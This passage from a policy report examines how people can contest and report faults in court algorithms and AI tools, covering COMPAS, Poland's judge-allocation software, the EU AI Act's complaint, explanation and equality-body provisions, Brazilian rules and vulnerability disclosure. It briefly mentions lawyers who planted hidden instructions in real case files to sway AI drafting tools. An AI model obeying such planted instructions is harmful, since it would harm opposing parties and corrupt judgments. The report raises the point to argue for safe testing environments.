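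The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State v. Loomis*. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into the score. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The court did require such scores to come with a written warning to judges that, among other things, the company keeps the weights secret and some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers.

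Checking the answers alone would not have revealed OxRec's swapped formulas, and it may not help much even when an answer is wrong. The law professor Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whom a parole board turned down after a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found a mistake in his questionnaire, but he could not show how much it had raised his score without knowing the weight COMPAS gave each answer.

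Courts already protect trade secrets in commercial disputes by letting the other side's expert inspect the material but forbidding the expert to share it. A criminal court could do the same with the method used to calculate a risk score, although the state would need to pay for the expert if the defendant couldn't afford one.

### Poland's case allocation software

Poland's justice ministry has used software to assign cases to judges since January 2018. The software draws judges at random under set rules, so it is closer to ordinary software than to modern AI. Outsiders have repeatedly gone to court to find out how it works. Some judges said they were receiving a disproportionate number of cases, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland*. The media also reported that the system had assigned the same judge several times to politically sensitive trials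 of the same person.

The older procedure was easier to check. Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* explains that courts assigned judges to criminal cases in order from a list that the parties could see. If the charge carried 25 years or life in prison, the prosecution or defence could ask for a draw and attend it.

The Moje Państwo Foundation, also known as ePaństwo, asked the ministry for the algorithm, meaning the steps that lead to the choice of a judge, while Watchdog Polska asked for the source code. The Digital Freedom Fund's *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland* (2022) dates the foundation's first-round defeat to September 2018. Watchdog Polska lost its first round on 11 December that year. In the source code case, the Warsaw administrative court held that code is a technical tool with no message about public matters, and that publishing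 it might help someone interfere with the draws. It wanted professional bodies such as the Supreme Audit Office, rather than the public, to check the software.

On 19 April 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled in the foundation's favour, holding that a step-by-step description of how the system assigns a case to a judge is public information, regardless of its technical form. The legal commentary *Algorytm służący automatyzacji wyznaczania składów orzekających w sądach powszechnych jako informacja publiczna* supports the ruling.

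The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams. Jan Żankowski, an engineer, reviewed them in the Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) and thought a programmer could write a working version from them. But to check a real draw, outsiders would also need the list of judges, the values assigned to each judge and a public source of randomness, such as lottery results. Otherwise someone could alter the running program or repeat a draw until the desired judge came up. Żankowski also asked who controlled a setting called "Exclude from the draw".

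The foundation sued again, this time for a report on all past draws. According to a ruling in the Supreme Administrative Court's online database, the system's reports and the values it used for each judge are also in principle public information. These records are more useful than the source code for detecting bias, because a researcher can use them to count how often each judge received each kind of case.

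The Warsaw court was partly right to trust professional bodies. According to DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information*, the Supreme Audit Office concluded that missing functions had prevented the project from achieving random and even allocation by the end of the office's audit. But expert checks can take a long time. In November 2025, almost eight years after the launch, the deputy justice minister Mazur (2025) told parliament that the ministry had commissioned a security audit that would cover the source code.

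A month earlier, Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek had said, citing IT specialists, that one person at the ministry could determine who received which case, according to 300polityka's *Żurek* (2025). If this is true, the 46 pages would not have revealed it, which was the danger Żankowski had described.

The Polish Ministry of Justice has since changed the rules for panels of three judges. The software still draws the judge who leads the case, but the court's president can have the other two chosen by an open rule, such as alphabetical order. Parties can check such a rule without source code, though a lawyer who knows whose turn is next might time a filing to get that judge. The ministry says that a year after the change there were practically no complaints about the system. This is encouraging, but the system could still have faults that parties can't see.

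### Correcting one case or repairing the system

Suppose a drafting tool ignores photographs of rent receipts. It drafts a judgment stating that a tenant provided no proof of payment, the judge signs it, and the tenant loses. On appeal, another court looks at the receipts and reverses the judgment. The appeal court does not need to ask why the first court missed them, so the tool keeps ignoring photographs in other cases.

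If a tenants' association finds five such judgments and complains to the court administration, technical staff may repair the tool within a week. But the judgments stand until the tenants appeal or, if it is too late to appeal, find a legal ground for reopening them.

A party should therefore use both routes, starting with the appeal, because a complaint about the system normally doesn't extend the deadline for appealing. Courts could also link the two routes. An appeal court that finds an error AI may have caused could send its judgment to the lower court's monitoring staff, and staff who confirm a fault could give the affected parties a short statement to use on appeal.

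The Victorian Law Reform Commission calls for an accessible way to give feedback. For people without a lawyer, this should mean being able to report a problem at the counter, by telephone or on paper, in their own language and without having to explain the cause. The court should print the contact details on every notice that mentions AI. Brazil's resolution already requires courts to publish information about each system through channels where the public can ask questions and make suggestions.

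### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be a party to the case, so a researcher or a charity can complain about a pattern across many cases.

The right is weak in other respects. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. The article does not guarantee the complainant an investigation, an answer or a deadline. EU data protection law is stronger, because it requires authorities to inform complainants of the outcome and lets them go to court if the authority does nothing. The European Commission's *Recital 170* makes clear that a complaint under Article 85 does not replace other remedies, so the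 party can still appeal.

People have been able to complain under Article 85 since 2 August 2026, but a complaint must concern a breach. Few complaints about a drafting tool are therefore likely to succeed before the high-risk duties start in December 2027. Complaints about ordinary transcription tools will have little chance of success even after that date.

Finding the right authority can also be difficult. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals an essential contribution to enforcement. In April 2026, however, its list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional. Denmark's entry was blank, although Denmark had already passed its law on the authorities. Complaints about high-risk judicial tools should normally go to a national authority, because the European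 Union excluded these tools from the AI Office's sole responsibility.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives individuals the right to ask a court to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The court must give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

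A useful answer to the tenant would be: "The tool drafted the findings of fact from the case file. The judge changed two sentences and did not open the photographs." The tenant could use these details on appeal. An answer that the court "used AI as a support tool" would be useless. The article does not specify how much detail the court must give.

A court might also reply that the judge, not the tool, made the decision. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output", and courts could disagree about whether that includes a draft the judge has revised. It should, because otherwise the right would cover almost no judgments. National law can also restrict the right, for example to protect the secrecy of deliberations.

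The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc says this mainly refers to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Those rules cover only fully automated decisions, so a judgment that a judge has reviewed will usually fall outside them. Article 86 could therefore matter more in courts than in fields where computers decide alone. But it entitles people to an explanation only of the decision in their own case, so they still cannot tell whether the tool treats other people differently.

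### Equality bodies and other authorities

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can look for such differences. Article 77 lets them request information and documents created under the Act when they need them for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has violated fundamental rights, a body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. The authority must organise the tests within a reasonable time and involve the body closely.

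An equality body that receives twenty complaints about a drafting tool from members of one ethnic group could ask for tests on pairs of files that differ only in the person's name. None of the complainants could order such a test alone. Article 77 is therefore the Act's best route for reporting bias, though complainants have to persuade the equality body to take up the matter.

Before the Digital Omnibus, equality bodies had a right under the Act to request documents on high-risk systems and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they make the request to that authority, which obtains the material from the provider or the court if necessary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows the old and new wording together. The extra step could delay an inquiry if the authority is slow, but the authority must act without undue delay and cooperate closely, and it has the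 technical staff that many equality bodies lack. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a court or company directly.

They must treat what they receive as confidential, so a complainant may learn the result without seeing the evidence.

### What outsiders can see in Brazil

Brazil gives these powers mainly to institutions that regularly appear in court. Under Article 5 of Resolution 615/2025, the bar association, the prosecution service and other "legitimate entities" have access to a system's impact assessment if there are reports or signs that the system has violated fundamental rights. They can also petition the national committee to consider an audit. Under Article 12, the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and government lawyers have access, as applicable, to audit and monitoring reports, and to the system's settings throughout its life.

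Access to an AI tool's settings is unusual, but it can help people report bias sooner. A public defender who could read a drafting tool's fixed instructions might find one to summarise the prosecution's case first and the defence's case in one paragraph. The defender could report this without waiting for a pattern to appear across hundreds of judgments.

But Brazilian courts have produced hardly any impact assessments, so outsiders have few to inspect. For drafting tools classed as low-risk, the bar association would have to rely on monitoring reports or ask the committee to raise the risk class, which its voting rules make difficult.

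An individual litigant has no such rights under these two articles and has to persuade an institution to act. This requirement filters out weak complaints, but a person with an unpopular case may find no institution willing to help. The resolution does not define "legitimate entities", so it is unclear whether a university research group qualifies.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers can report weaknesses through an established process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher tells the organisation privately, and the organisation acknowledges the report within a few days. It then has an agreed period, often 90 days, to repair the weakness before the researcher publishes the details. In return, the organisation promises not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and within its rules.

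Courts need people to report faults in their systems. In 2023 the security researcher Jason Parker disclosed flaws in online court record systems in five American states. The flaws had exposed confidential documents, including mental health evaluations and witness testimony. These systems did not depend on AI, but an AI summarising tool with access to the same files could also leak them.

Some of the main rules on disclosing security weaknesses do not cover the judiciary. In the United States, a 2020 directive requires only federal civilian agencies in the executive branch to publish a disclosure policy. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity excludes the judiciary from its definition of public administration, but it requires each member state to name a response team that accepts reports, anonymously if the reporter wishes, and contacts the product's supplier. A researcher who finds a weakness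 in a commercial drafting tool can therefore report it to this team even if the court has no disclosure policy.

Britain's Ministry of Justice, whose courts agency supports the courts of England and Wales, has a disclosure policy. Such policies usually deal with security, which covers only some AI faults. NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition includes a hidden instruction that gets past a tool's filter, but not a tool that plays down one ethnic group's evidence, because that harm occurs without an attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in its model policy, even asks people not to report weaknesses that nobody can exploit. A court that wants reports of errors and bias therefore has to ask for them explicitly.

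It also has to define good-faith testing. The lawyers in Pará and Salvador put their hidden instructions into real cases, where they could have harmed the other side. Courts should not accept testing as an excuse for that. Researchers need a separate copy of the tool and invented case files. The Victorian Law Reform Commission describes safeguards for such test environments, including a gate that lets data in but not out, access controls, audit logs and confidentiality terms for outsiders. The contract with the provider should also protect good-faith testers from claims by the provider, since a promise by the court alone does not stop a company from suing.

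### Does bias fit this model?

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that companies with general-purpose AI models should accept reports of many more kinds of flaws, not only security weaknesses. It proposes standard report forms, legal protection for good-faith researchers and a shared centre that passes reports on to everyone affected. The centre would suit courts well because many court tools use the same few language models, so a flaw in one tool may appear in others.

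Evidence of bias requires many examples, whereas a security researcher can often prove a weakness with one. Suppose a public defender's office checks transcripts for 150 clients with one accent and 150 with another. It finds material errors in 15 transcripts from the first group and 5 from the second. This difference is probably not due to chance. But if the office had checked only transcripts that clients complained about, the difference could mean that one group complains more. The report form should therefore ask how the reporter chose the cases.

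A bias bounty, which pays people for finding bias, avoids this problem if entrants can run the system themselves. Twitter held one in 2021 for the algorithm that had cropped photographs in its users' feeds. It published the code and offered prizes worth $7,000 in total. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces step by step and measured how the algorithm responded. The algorithm tended to favour faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another prize-winning entry found that it favoured English text over Arabic in images.

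Twitter's bounty worked because outsiders could test as many images as they liked. A court could offer the same access to a drafting tool in a closed test environment, and might learn a lot for a modest prize. A country whose courts work in two languages could first test whether the tool summarises both equally well. However, Twitter had already largely stopped using the algorithm, so the bounty does not show whether an organisation would repair or withdraw a tool it still depends on. Tests on invented case files also do not show how judges respond to biased drafts in real cases.

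Biases should usually be made public sooner than security weaknesses. A security researcher keeps quiet during the repair because attackers could use the details. Keeping quiet about most biases mainly protects the court's reputation, while more people receive biased drafts. A court could publish a short warning as soon as its staff have reproduced the result. The exception is a bias that lawyers can exploit, such as one that favours claims containing certain phrases.

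### Keeping reports useful

A party may complain about AI to delay a trial or to have a judge removed. The best safeguard is a rule that a complaint about a system does not pause the case unless a judge finds that the fault could affect it. But a person without a lawyer may miss the deadline for an appeal while waiting for an answer. When the court acknowledges the complaint, it should therefore tell the person in plain language that the deadline is still running and where to get help. Courts should punish only complaints that are deliberately false, because people who fear a fine for being wrong will not report faults.

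Anyone can also use a chatbot to produce hundreds of plausible but worthless reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports after receiving many poor ones written by AI. A court could limit rewards to organised bounties and require a case number or a reproducible test for each report. It should group similar reports instead of deleting them, since fifty people may have noticed the same fault. A strict form would exclude many people who have no lawyer and cannot name the tool or its version. For them, a case number and a sentence about what went wrong should be enough, and staff can look up the rest in the log.

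Reports can expose confidential files, for example when a father attaches a psychologist's assessment of his child to show that an AI summary misquoted it. The court should offer a secure upload page, ask researchers to use invented files, and forbid anyone who reports a fault from publishing sealed material. These rules are hardest on people without a lawyer, who may not know what they can safely share and may decide not to report the problem. Staff should remove the confidential details for them, and the rules should expressly allow them to show the original to a lawyer, an advice centre or an equality body.
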